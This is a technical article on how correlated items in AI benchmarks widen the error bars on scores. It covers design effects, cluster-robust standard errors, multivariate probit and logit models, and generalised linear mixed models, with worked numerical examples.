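# Correlated benchmark items and the confidence of AI evaluation scores: multivariate probit and generalised linear mixed models

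## Binary benchmark scores and the independence assumption

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks that developers and outside testers use to measure AI systems. MMLU, for instance, has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from public code repositories. Most benchmarks mark each item (one question or task) as 1 if the system solves it and 0 if it does not, and the headline score is the share of items solved. Careful evaluators report an error bar beside the score. The usual formula for that error bar assumes that the items are independent, but on many benchmarks they are not, because groups of items share a reading passage, a template or a repository, and a model tends to get the items in a group right or wrong together.

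Statisticians have handled correlated binary data for decades in surveys, medical trials and psychology. Their simplest methods only correct the error bar. Two families of models, the multivariate probit and the generalised linear mixed model, also describe the dependence between observations. All of these methods start from the variance of an average of zeros and ones.

### From right-or-wrong marks to an error bar

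Write s_i for the score on item i, n for the number of items, and p for the probability that the model solves an item picked at random. The accuracy s̄ is the sum of the scores divided by n. A single 0/1 score has variance p(1 − p): squaring a zero or a one changes nothing, so the mean of s² is p, and subtracting the squared mean leaves p − p². The variance of the average then has two parts, one from the items singly and one from every pair of different items:

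Var(s̄) = (1/n²) × [ Σ Var(s_i) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(s_i, s_j) ]

If the items are independent, every covariance is zero. What remains is n × p(1 − p)/n², and putting the observed accuracy in place of the unknown p gives the naive standard error:

SE_naive = √( s̄(1 − s̄)/n )

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting this figure with every score, together with a more general version for items that earn partial credit. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 items, a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 3.9 points, so its interval extends nearly 8 points each way even if the items are independent.

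Assuming independence removes the covariances between items from the calculation. There are n(n − 1) covariances but only n variances, so even small covariances can matter. A bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the data, makes the same assumption if it resamples items one at a time.

### Which accuracy the error bar describes

Miller justifies attaching uncertainty to a benchmark score by imagining that the items were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population of similar items, and that the evaluator wants to know how the model would do on that population. This justification applies even to a model that always gives the same answer to the same question, and so gets the same score every time it takes the benchmark.

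Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish the two possible targets. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of similar items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the difference with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The second model certainly has the higher benchmark accuracy, but the gap is very weak evidence that it would score higher on the wider population, because the number of correct answers out of 100 has a standard deviation of 5.

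The variance splits accordingly. Let x_i be the probability that the model solves item i on a given attempt. Then, for independent items with one attempt each,

Var(s̄) = [ Var(x) + E(x(1 − x)) ] / n

Var(x) measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model, and E(x(1 − x)) measures the chance variation in individual attempts. In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so difficulty contributes 1/12 and chance contributes 1/6. They add up to 1/4, which is p(1 − p) at an accuracy of one half. The standard error for benchmark accuracy alone should include only the chance term, which makes it about 18% smaller than the naive one. More attempts per item bring that error towards zero, but the standard error for generalised accuracy stays above zero because repeating the same questions does not reduce Var(x)/n.

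The naive error bar therefore describes, at best, the uncertainty in generalised accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work by Keller and colleagues, likewise states that the interval from the simple average is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. It is valid for generalised accuracy only if the items were drawn independently from the population. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

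Generalised accuracy is the relevant quantity for most people who quote a mathematics score, because they mean to say something about mathematics beyond the fixed items. In some cases only the fixed items matter, and Wang mentions a driving-theory test with published questions and benchmarks made of specific open problems as examples.

This distinction also explains where the dependence between items comes from. Suppose ten items share a template that is hard for a model. With the benchmark held fixed, the template's difficulty is a constant for those ten items and creates no covariance between them. Covariance appears when the template is treated as a random draw from a population of templates, because a different draw would have changed all ten outcomes.

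Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had small models answer a fixed set of questions 30 to 100 times and looked for groups of questions that they got right on the same passes and wrong on the others. Ali detected no such groups in any of the twelve runs where every answer had its own random seed. Groups did appear when all the questions in a pass shared one seed or one set of worked examples in the prompt. The null result is limited because the models had at most 8 billion parameters and, in simulations, the test detected a dependent group of only nine questions at most a quarter of the time. Still, the results fit the theory and suggest that dependence between a single model's attempts comes mostly from the evaluator's set-up.

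### How outcomes become dependent

Shared source material is the most familiar cause of correlation between items. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is liable to miss several questions about it. Templates have the same effect. GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, produces many variants from each template, and SWE-bench takes all its tasks from 12 Python repositories (Qiu, 2026, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*). The prompts in safety tests also typically come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). A group of items with a common source is called a cluster.

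Translating benchmark questions produces clusters of related items by design. MGSM, a multilingual test of school mathematics, has 2,500 items, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that cannot do the arithmetic a problem requires will probably fail it in every language.

Treating repeated answers to one question as independent is an easier mistake to avoid, but people still make it. An evaluator who asks each of n questions K times has Kn scores but only n questions. Miller warns that computing a standard error as if all Kn scores came from separate questions is wrong however much data there is. Averaging the K answers to each question first removes the problem, and UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* says that Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), does this by default. The Python library in *evalci* (2026) instead keeps the answers to one question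 together when it resamples. Whether a rate is measured per prompt or per response can also change what it means. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 2 model reported four flagged cases among 328 harmful prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. In one of those four cases, about half of the sampled responses were bad. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* concludes that the published numbers do not reveal the rate per response, though responses are what users receive.

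When every item uses the same prompt wording, a wording that happens to suit a model slightly raises its chance of answering each item correctly, and adding items does not average this out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a variance formula in which the term for prompt wording is divided by the number of wordings but not by the number of items. Accordingly, naive intervals in the paper's simulations miss the true value more often as the benchmark grows. In its MMLU experiment, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Wording was a minor source of error there, since prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance and differences between items made up most of the rest. But if a spread of 1.4 points carried over to a test with 10,000 items, it would be nearly four times the naive standard error.

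Finally, several models usually answer the same items, and their results are correlated, partly because some questions are harder for every model. Their wrong answers can also match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. This correlation doesn't change the error bar on a single model's score, but it often shrinks the error bar on the difference between two models' scores, because the difficulty of an item that is hard for both cancels out.

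### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

How much a cluster widens the error bar depends on how alike its items are. The standard measure is the intraclass correlation, ρ: the correlation between the 0/1 scores of two items from the same cluster. Let π_c be the model's solve rate on items of the kind found in cluster c, and let τ² be the variance of that rate from cluster to cluster. Two items from one cluster have nothing in common except π_c, so their covariance is τ², and dividing by the variance of a single score gives

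ρ = τ² / ( p(1 − p) )

ρ is therefore also the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, use both readings for diabetes patients who attend the same doctors' practice. They add a warning that carries over directly to benchmarks. Software for logistic models often prints an intraclass correlation for an unobserved continuous variable behind the 0/1 outcome, and that number does not belong in the formulas below.

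Now put the covariances back into the variance of the sum. Take G clusters of m items each, so that n = Gm. Every item has m − 1 companions in its own cluster and has covariance ρp(1 − p) with each of them. It has no covariance with items elsewhere. The pairs therefore add n(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) to the sum, and

Var(s̄) = [ p(1 − p)/n ] × [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

The factor on the right is the design effect (deff), the true variance of the score divided by its variance under independence. The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term in 1965. The square root of the design effect is the standard-error ratio, the factor by which the error bar should grow.

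The design effect multiplies ρ by m − 1, so even a very small correlation can matter in a large cluster. With 200 items per cluster and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is almost 5, and the error bar should be more than twice as wide as one that assumes independence. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) emphasise this point in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, who call the same expression the Moulton factor.

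Real clusters are rarely equal in size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) follows Kish and replaces m with the average cluster size, which is reasonable when sizes are similar but gives too small a correction when they are not. If ρ is the same in every cluster, counting the pairs exactly replaces m with Σm_c²/n, where m_c is the size of cluster c. Big clusters dominate that sum. For example, two clusters of 1 and 19 items have an average size of 10, but the exact formula gives 18.1.

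Dividing n by the design effect yields the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

n_eff = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

As m grows with G fixed, n_eff approaches but never exceeds G/ρ, so generating more variants of the same templates soon adds little precision. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cautions that using n_eff as the item count in an exact binomial calculation is only a rough approximation, because n_eff describes variance.

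### Cluster-robust standard errors

An evaluator with item-level results does not need to know ρ beforehand, or to assume that it is the same in every cluster. The cluster-robust standard error takes the covariances from the data. In Miller's version, with s_{i,c} for the score on item i of cluster c,

SE_cluster = √( SE_naive² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) )

The triple sum covers every pair of items within each cluster. A pair adds to the variance when both items fall on the same side of the average and subtracts from it when they fall on opposite sides. If ρ = 0, the products of the items' deviations from the average cancel on average, and the formula reduces to the naive standard error. If ρ = 1, all the items in a cluster have the same score, so each cluster counts as one observation, and for clusters of equal size the formula reduces to √( s̄(1 − s̄)/G ).

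MacKinnon and colleagues stress that the method assumes the evaluator knows which item belongs to which cluster and that different clusters are independent. Clusters that are too narrow violate the second assumption. For example, several GSM-Symbolic templates come from the same original question, so clustering by template may not account for all the dependence.

The number of clusters also matters, because variation between clusters is estimated only from the clusters in the sample. With few clusters, the standard error tends to be too small. The most common small-sample correction, applied to a plain average, multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. This factor is 1.01 for 100 templates and 1.09 for 12 repositories, so the correction helps only slightly. With a single cluster, the deviations from the average sum to zero, and the uncorrected formula gives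 a standard error of exactly zero. A benchmark run under one prompt wording has only one cluster with respect to wording, so the variance between wordings can be estimated only by running other wordings.

Most scorers in Inspect have a built-in standard error, but it doesn't account for clustering unless the evaluator names a clustering variable.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, made from 100 templates with 10 variants each. A model solves 70% of the items, and the intraclass correlation within templates is 0.3. The solve rates of the templates then vary around 70% with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, which is a large but not unusual spread.

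The naive standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.45 points. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Multiplying the naive standard error by its square root, 1.92, gives a corrected standard error of 2.79 points. The effective sample size is 1,000/3.7, or about 270. The corrected 95% interval is roughly 64.5% to 75.5%, compared with a naive interval of 67.2% to 72.8%.

Coverage, the share of repeated draws in which an interval contains the true value, expresses the same error more vividly. The naive interval succeeds whenever the score lands within 1.96 naive standard errors of the truth. Measured in true standard errors, that distance is only 1.96/√deff. If the score is approximately normal around the true value, then

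coverage = 2Φ(1.96/√deff) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A design effect of 3.7 gives 2Φ(1.02) − 1, or about 69%. The nominal 95% interval misses the generalised accuracy almost one time in three, instead of one time in twenty. The same benchmark with other values of ρ gives:

| ρ | Design effect | Corrected standard error (points) | Effective sample size | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
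|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.45 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.75 | 690 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 526 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 2.79 | 270 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.40 | 182 | 60% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.58 | 100 | 46% |

At ρ = 0.3, going from 10 variants per template to 50 would require 4,000 more items but raise the effective sample size only from 270 to 318, and no number of variants could raise it above 333. Reaching the precision calculated with the naive formula would take 370 templates with 10 variants each. Standard-error ratios for existing benchmarks fall both below and above the ratio in this example, from 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H, in Miller's measurements, to about 6 on *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial-maintenance questions generated from shared rules.

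## The multivariate probit model

The multivariate probit model specifies the joint distribution of all the scores in a cluster. It can therefore be used to calculate the probability that an AI model solves all ten variants of a template, and to predict how strong the dependence between scores would be at a different accuracy. A cluster-robust standard error can't be used for either purpose, because it corrects the error bar without modelling how the covariances within a cluster arise.

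### Latent variables, thresholds and the likelihood

Take one cluster of m items. The multivariate probit supposes that a continuous, unobserved variable z_j lies behind each score s_j. One can think of z_j as the margin by which the AI model's ability exceeds what item j demands. The score is 1 if the margin is positive:

z_j = μ_j + ε_j

s_j = 1 if z_j > 0, and 0 otherwise

(ε_1, …, ε_m) ~ N(0, R)

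The mean μ_j can be a constant or a regression on features of the item, such as its length or subject. The matrix R has ones on its diagonal and the latent correlations r_jk everywhere else. Whatever R is, item j alone follows an ordinary probit with accuracy Φ(μ_j), so an accuracy of 70% corresponds to μ_j = 0.52. The coefficients for one outcome therefore keep their meaning whichever other outcomes the analyst includes, which Chakraborty, Ou and Dunson (2021), in *Bayesian inference on high-dimensional multivariate binary responses*, count as a main attraction of the model.

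With two items, the latent variables define a point in a plane, and the four possible results (both solved, only the first, only the second, neither) correspond to the four quadrants. The probability of a result is the share of the bivariate normal distribution that lies in its quadrant. With m items the counterpart of a quadrant is an orthant, and the probability of a whole pattern of scores is

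Pr(s_1, …, s_m) = ∫_{A_1} … ∫_{A_m} φ_m(z; μ, R) dz

where φ_m is the multivariate normal density and A_j is the positive half-line if s_j = 1 and the rest of the line if s_j = 0. Clusters are independent of each other, so the likelihood of a full set of results is the product of these probabilities over clusters.

The diagonal of R contains ones because the data record only the signs of the latent variables, not their scale. For example, z_j is positive 69% of the time whether it has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 or mean 1 and standard deviation 2. *Bayesian Analysis of Multivariate Probit Models* (Chib and Greenberg, 1996) shows that multiplying each latent variable by its own positive constant leaves every outcome unchanged, so no amount of data could separate the means from the variances. Fixing every variance at 1 removes this ambiguity and turns the covariance matrix into a correlation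 matrix with m(m − 1)/2 free entries, which is 45 for a cluster of ten items and 4,950 for a cluster of a hundred.

### Coal miners, wheezing children and voters

Heckman (1977), in *Dummy Endogenous Variables in a Simultaneous Equation System*, traces the idea of a hidden continuous variable behind a yes-or-no outcome to Karl Pearson in 1900. J. R. Ashford and R. R. Sowden published the multivariate probit in 1970. Amemiya (1975) retells their example of coal miners in *Qualitative Response Models*. A miner becomes breathless when his tolerance falls below a fixed level, and he wheezes when a second tolerance falls below its own level. Average tolerance depends on age, and the two tolerances are jointly normal with a correlation that the analyst estimates.

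For the next 25 years few people used the model, mainly because its likelihood was hard to evaluate. Chib and Greenberg's *Analysis of multivariate probit models* (*Biometrika*, 1998) offered a general simulation method.

One of their datasets records whether each of 537 children in Ohio wheezed at ages 7, 8, 9 and 10, so it resembles a benchmark with four items per cluster. The intercept was −1.126 when the four records were treated as independent and −1.121 when the model allowed a common latent correlation, but its posterior standard deviation, the Bayesian counterpart of a standard error, rose from 0.047 to 0.062. Ignoring the dependence barely changed the estimate but made it look too precise, as happens with a benchmark score.

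The common latent correlation in that study was about 0.58, and the data favoured a single correlation over six separate ones. In the employment records of married women in 520 households over seven years, however, the correlations mostly fell as the years grew further apart, and the evidence for 21 separate correlations over a single one was overwhelming. A single correlation is a natural choice for interchangeable variants of a template. Items in a long conversation may be more like the employment records, with neighbouring items more strongly correlated than distant ones.

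Estimating even a single correlation precisely takes many clusters. Chib and Greenberg had two yes-or-no answers from each of 95 residents of Troy, Michigan, and their 95% interval for the latent correlation ran from −0.10 to 0.59. In each of the three datasets, every person also supplied the same set of outcomes, a kind of repetition that many benchmarks lack.

### Estimation and its cost

Orthant probabilities have no general closed formula. Drawing many latent vectors and counting how often they land in the right orthant gives an estimate, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of items grows. For ten independent items at 50% accuracy, only one draw in 1,024 gives a particular pattern on average, and for thirty items only about one in a billion does.

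**Data augmentation** avoids the integral by treating the latent variables as further unknowns. Albert and Chib (1993), in *Bayesian analysis of binary and polychotomous response data*, combined it with Gibbs sampling, which draws each group of unknowns in turn while holding the others fixed. Chib and Greenberg's sampler for the multivariate probit repeats three steps:

1. Draw each z_j from its normal distribution given the other latent variables in the cluster, keeping to positive values if the AI model solved the item and to negative values if it failed.
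2. Draw the regression coefficients. Once the z_j have values, this is an ordinary regression with normal errors.
3. Propose a new correlation matrix, and accept or reject it according to how well it fits the current z_j.

In the wheezing study they ran 10,000 rounds after discarding the first 500, and the collected draws then approximated the posterior distribution.

The first two steps take little computation. The third is the bottleneck because a correlation matrix must be positive definite, meaning that every weighted sum of the latent variables must have positive variance. The sampler rejects any proposal that breaks this rule, which wastes computation. Chib and Greenberg recommend their simplest proposal only for fewer than five correlations, and a cluster of four items has six. For the 21 correlations in the employment data, they updated the matrix in four blocks and searched for the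 peak of the distribution before each update.

In *Efficient data augmentation for multivariate probit models with panel data*, Chin, Gunawan and colleagues (2018) sample an unconstrained triangular matrix and compute the correlation matrix from it, which guarantees that the correlation matrix is valid. They draw the samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the posterior to make long moves. The number of unknowns still grows with the square of m. Chakraborty and colleagues add that successive draws stay correlated for longer when an outcome is nearly always 0 or nearly always 1, as is normal on a benchmark that an AI model has almost mastered.

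**Simulated likelihood** estimates the integral using random draws chosen to match the observed signs. The standard method is GHK, named after John Geweke, Vassilis Hajivassiliou and Michael Keane. Wikipedia's *Multivariate probit model* classes it as importance sampling. GHK starts from a triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = R and writes z = μ + Lu, where the u_j are independent standard normals. Then z_1 depends only on u_1, z_2 only on u_1 and u_2, and so on. The algorithm computes the probability that z_1 has the observed sign and draws a u_1 that produces it. Given that u_1, it computes the probability that z_2 has the observed sign, draws a suitable u_2, and continues to item m. The product of the m probabilities is an unbiased estimate of the orthant probability, and the algorithm averages it over many draws. For two items with 50% accuracy and r = 0.5, the first factor for "both solved"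 is 1/2 and the second averages 2/3, so the estimate averages 1/3.

Every draw falls in the orthant, but each takes on the order of m² operations, and fitting the model requires a new set of draws for every cluster at each new set of parameter values. The items must also be drawn one after another, because each draw depends on the earlier ones. Chen, Xue and Gomes (2018), in *End-to-End Learning for the Deep Multivariate Probit Model*, note that this makes such methods poorly suited to graphics processors, which do many calculations at once.

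**Factor structures** make large clusters manageable. Chen and colleagues split the latent errors into a correlated part and an independent part. Once the correlated part has a value, the items are independent, and the probability of a pattern is a simple product. Their method averages that product over parallel draws. In the worst case it could need on the order of 2^(2m) draws for a given relative accuracy, but their tighter bound is much smaller when a few common factors produce all the correlations. With a single factor f that affects all items equally,

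z_j = μ_j + √r f + √(1 − r) u_j

Pr(s_1, …, s_m) = ∫ Π_j Φ( ±(μ_j + √r f)/√(1 − r) ) φ(f) df

with a plus sign for items solved and a minus sign for items failed. The m-dimensional integral has become one-dimensional, and the work grows only in proportion to m. This version is the random-intercept probit, one of the generalised linear mixed models. More factors, with separate loadings for each item, allow richer patterns: two factors for a hundred items need about 200 loadings in place of 4,950 correlations. The price is that a few factors may miss a link between two particular items, such as a pair of near-duplicates.

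At 50% accuracy and r = 0.5, the integrand for "all solved" in the one-factor formula is Φ(f)^m φ(f), and the integral is exactly 1/(m + 1). An AI model would then solve all ten variants of a template with probability 1/11, or 9%, whereas multiplying the ten accuracies gives 0.1%. An evaluator who wants to predict how often an AI model gets every variant right therefore needs to model the dependence between variants. In *Clinical Prediction Models to Predict the Risk of Multiple Binary Outcomes*, Martin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) compare six methods on simulated and hospital data for patients at risk of several diseases. They likewise advise against multiplying separately predicted risks when the outcomes are correlated.

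**Pairwise estimation** fits the model two outcomes at a time instead of using the full likelihood. Chakraborty and colleagues first fit an ordinary probit to each outcome and then a bivariate probit to each pair, so no integral has more than two dimensions and the pairs can run in parallel. They designed the method for ecological surveys that record a thousand species or more. They found that plugging the first-stage estimates into the second stage can badly bias the correlations and make their intervals unreliable, so their method carries the first-stage uncertainty forward. *Estimation of Multivariate Probit Models via Bivariate Probit* also builds on pairs and avoids simulation. Pairs are enough to compute an error bar, because the variance of an average depends only on variances and pairwise covariances. However, separately estimated correlations do not always form a positive-definite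 matrix, and when they don't, they do not define a joint distribution.

| Method | Dependence parameters for m items | What grows with m |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation, free matrix | m(m − 1)/2 | Difficulty of updating the matrix; number of rounds needed |
| GHK, free matrix | m(m − 1)/2 | Operations per draw, roughly as m²; number of draws needed |
| k common factors | about mk | Work per evaluation, in proportion to mk; the integral keeps k dimensions |
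| Separate pairs | m(m − 1)/2 | Number of two-dimensional fits, roughly as m²/2 |

### When one answer affects another

Correlated errors are suitable when the outcomes share a cause. In Amemiya's example of the miners, breathlessness and wheezing both reflect the state of the miner's lungs, and neither causes the other. He contrasts them with a consumer who may buy a car and a house. Buying the house leaves less money for the car, so one outcome directly affects the other.

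Benchmarks have both kinds of dependence. The answers to ten questions about one passage share a cause, the AI model's reading of that passage. If part (b) of a problem asks the AI model to use its answer to part (a), an error in (a) directly makes an error in (b) more likely. The same applies when an AI agent starts its second task from the files it produced in the first.

The recursive bivariate probit allows for both. In the notation used here, with the earlier question first,

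z_1 = μ_1 + ε_1

z_2 = μ_2 + α s_1 + ε_2

where α is the direct effect of solving the first question and r, the correlation of ε_1 and ε_2, represents shared causes. The likelihood is no harder than before. Coban (2021), in *rbiprobit*, a presentation of software for this model, cites the econometrician William Greene for the point that the likelihood can treat s_1 like any other predictor, even though it is itself an outcome.

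Separating α from r is harder. Suppose an AI model solves each of two questions half the time, but solves the second 2/3 of the time after solving the first and only 1/3 of the time after failing it. These figures could come from a shared cause (a latent correlation of r = 0.5, with α = 0) or from a direct effect of the first answer on the second (r = 0, μ_2 = −0.43 and α = 0.86). The table of results has three free proportions and the model has four parameters, so more data of the same kind would not separate the two explanations. Supplying the correct answer to the first question every time would separate them, because accuracy on the second would stay at 50% under a shared cause and rise to 67% under a direct effect.

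Economists usually look for a predictor that affects the first outcome but has no direct effect on the second. They disagree about whether the model strictly requires such a predictor. *A note on the identification in two equations probit model* (Méango and Mourifié, 2013) disputes an earlier argument that it does not. An AI evaluator can do better by supplying the correct first answer in a random half of the runs and comparing accuracy on the second question between the two halves.

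The distinction also affects the error bar for benchmark accuracy. Shared difficulty does not contribute to it because the items are fixed, but direct effects do. If the AI model gets part (a) right on some runs and wrong on others, its score on part (b) varies with its score on part (a). The calculation therefore has to treat linked questions as one unit, but it can count questions that only share a passage separately.

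### Why mutual feedback fails

The model is generally not a valid probability model if each outcome enters the other's equation, with s_2 affecting z_1 through a coefficient γ as well as s_1 affecting z_2 through α. Suppose μ_1 = μ_2 = 0 and α = γ = 1, and let both errors be −0.5. If the AI model solves both items, each latent variable is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which is consistent with solving both. If it fails both, each latent variable is −0.5, which is consistent with failing both. The equations therefore allow two results for the same errors. This happens whenever both errors lie between −1 and 0, which has probability 0.117 if they are independent, so the probabilities of the four results add up to 1.117. With α = −1 and γ = 1, an equally probable region of errors is consistent with no result, and the probabilities add up to 0.883.

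Lewbel (2007), in *Coherency and Completeness of Structural Models Containing a Dummy Endogenous Variable*, calls a model coherent and complete if it yields exactly one outcome for every value of the predictors, parameters and errors. Heckman had proved the necessary restriction for a general two-equation system, and Hajivassiliou (2008), in *Novel Approaches to Coherency Conditions in LDV Models*, writes it for two binary outcomes as αγ = 0, where α and γ are the effects of each outcome on the other. At least one effect must be zero, which leaves the recursive model. Questions that an AI model answers in a fixed order, without revising earlier answers, satisfy this condition. Items that earn partial credit need a similar condition. According to *The Anatomy of Dependence in Multivariate Ordered Choice* (2022), a model of two graded outcomes is coherent only if, wherever two grade boundaries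 meet, at most one of them shifts with the other outcome.

Hajivassiliou regards the condition as too restrictive for economics, where feedback in both directions is often the interesting case. He shows that if theory fixes the signs of α and γ in advance, an estimator can exclude the problematic region of errors and recover both effects. The treatment of feedback can change the estimates greatly. In a study of firms that he co-wrote, the estimated effect of financing constraints on innovation ranged from −1.29 to more than +0.55 depending on the specification, and every estimate was statistically significant.

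### The multivariate logit

A second family of models puts each outcome in the other's equation without contradiction. Honoré, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneity in Binary Outcome Models with an Application to Employment for Couples*, build on a version that Peter Schmidt and Robert Strauss proposed in 1975. For two items it specifies

log-odds(s_1 = 1 given s_2) = a_1 + λ s_2

log-odds(s_2 = 1 given s_1) = a_2 + λ s_1

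These equations describe how well one score predicts the other, and they do not claim that either score produces the other. The association term λ has to be the same in both. Amemiya shows why by comparing the probability of solving both items with the probability of solving neither. One can get from "neither" to "both" by adding the first item and then the second, or in the opposite order, and the two routes give the same ratio only if the terms are equal. The joint probability is then

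Pr(s_1, s_2) = exp(a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + λ s_1 s_2) / D

where D makes the four probabilities add up to 1. The term λ is the logarithm of the odds ratio, Pr(1,1)Pr(0,0)/[Pr(1,0)Pr(0,1)]. In the example with conditional accuracies of 2/3 and 1/3, the odds ratio is 4 and λ is 1.39.

With m items there is a λ for every pair, and D becomes a sum over 2^m patterns, which is 1,024 terms for ten items and more than a billion for thirty. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate Multinomial Logit Model with ANOVA Decomposition for Correlated Categorical Outcomes*, avoid the sum by multiplying the conditional probabilities of the separate outcomes. This composite likelihood gives consistent but somewhat less precise estimates.

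The logit is attractive for small clusters because it has no multidimensional integral, but its parameters are hard to interpret. The constant a_j is the log-odds of solving item j when the AI model fails all the others, so it changes when the analyst adds an item to the cluster, and an item's accuracy isn't a parameter. Heckman also objects that λ mixes direct effects with shared unobserved causes. This matters little for an error bar, because the variance depends on the total covariance, whatever its source.

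### From latent correlation to the correlation of scores

The design effect requires ρ, the correlation between the 0/1 scores, but the multivariate probit estimates r, the correlation between the latent variables. At 50% accuracy the conversion is a matter of geometry. Write the second latent variable as z_2 = r z_1 + √(1 − r²) u, where u is independent of z_1. The joint distribution of z_1 and u is the same in every direction from the origin, so the probability of any wedge is its angle divided by 2π. The wedge in which z_1 and z_2 are both positive has an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), and therefore

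Pr(both solved) = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π)

Subtracting the 1/4 expected under independence and dividing by the variance of a single score, which is also 1/4, gives

ρ = (2/π) arcsin(r)

For r = 0.5, the arcsine is π/6 and ρ is 1/3, so a cluster of ten items has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4.0. Using r instead of ρ would give 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and make the error bar 17% too wide.

At other accuracies the conversion needs the bivariate normal distribution function Φ_2, which Martin, Sperrin and colleagues use to compute joint risks. For two items with the same accuracy p,

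ρ = [ Φ_2(a, a; r) − p² ] / [ p(1 − p) ], where a = Φ⁻¹(p)

The same latent correlation of 0.5 has very different consequences along the scale:

| Accuracy | ρ when r = 0.5 | Design effect, 10 items per cluster | Chance of failing a second item after failing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 4.0 | 67% |
| 70% | 0.32 | 3.9 | 52% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 95% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 99% | 0.12 | 2.1 | 13% |
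| 99.9% | 0.05 | 1.5 | 5% |

For any r below 1, ρ falls towards zero as accuracy nears 100% or, by symmetry, 0%. At 99% accuracy, the mistaken design effect of 5.5 makes the error bar about 60% too wide. Failures still cluster at this accuracy, since an AI model that fails 1% of items overall has a 13% chance of failing an item if it has failed another in the same cluster.

Unequal accuracies shrink ρ further. If an AI model solves one variant of a template half the time and another 90% of the time, the correlation between the two scores cannot exceed 1/3, even if the latent correlation is 1. For this reason, Honoré and colleagues warn against comparing correlations between groups with different success rates. In their data on American couples, the correlation between the spouses' employment is about 0.17 for both White and Black couples, but the odds ratios are 2.5 and 2.2. Likewise, a fall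 in ρ as AI models improve does not prove that the latent correlation between their errors has fallen.

Converting r from one accuracy to another also relies heavily on the assumption of normal latent variables. At 50% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.5 and an odds ratio of 4 describe the same pair of items. If accuracy rises to 99%, keeping the latent correlation at 0.5 gives ρ = 0.12, while keeping the odds ratio at 4 gives only ρ = 0.03. With ten items per cluster, the design effects are 2.1 and 1.25. Data from an AI model at 50% accuracy cannot determine which value of ρ is right for a model at 99%, so it is safer to estimate ρ directly from the stronger model's results, provided it has enough failures.

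## Generalised linear mixed models

A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) represents dependence through effects that groups of outcomes share, whereas the multivariate probit uses a correlation matrix. For example, a hard template lowers the chance of success on all its variants, and a hard item lowers it for every AI model that attempts it. The analyst puts these effects into one regression equation and estimates how much each kind of effect varies. The random-intercept probit is the simplest case, but a GLMM can also include several AI models and several levels of grouping.

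### A model for benchmark scores

Let s_icm be the score of AI model m on item i in cluster c, and let π_icm be the probability that this score is 1. A suitable GLMM is

g(π_icm) = β_m + u_c + v_ic

u_c ~ N(0, τ²), v_ic ~ N(0, ω²)

The link function g converts a probability into an unbounded number. The logit link is log(π/(1 − π)), and the probit link is Φ⁻¹(π). Each AI model has a fixed effect β_m, a constant that the analyst estimates. The cluster effect u_c and the item effect v_ic are random effects, so the analyst estimates their variances instead of a separate parameter for every cluster and item. Outcomes are independent given all the effects, so two scores are correlated only if they share a random effect. Here τ² is a variance on the logit or probit scale, whereas in the formula for ρ it was the variance of the solve rates.

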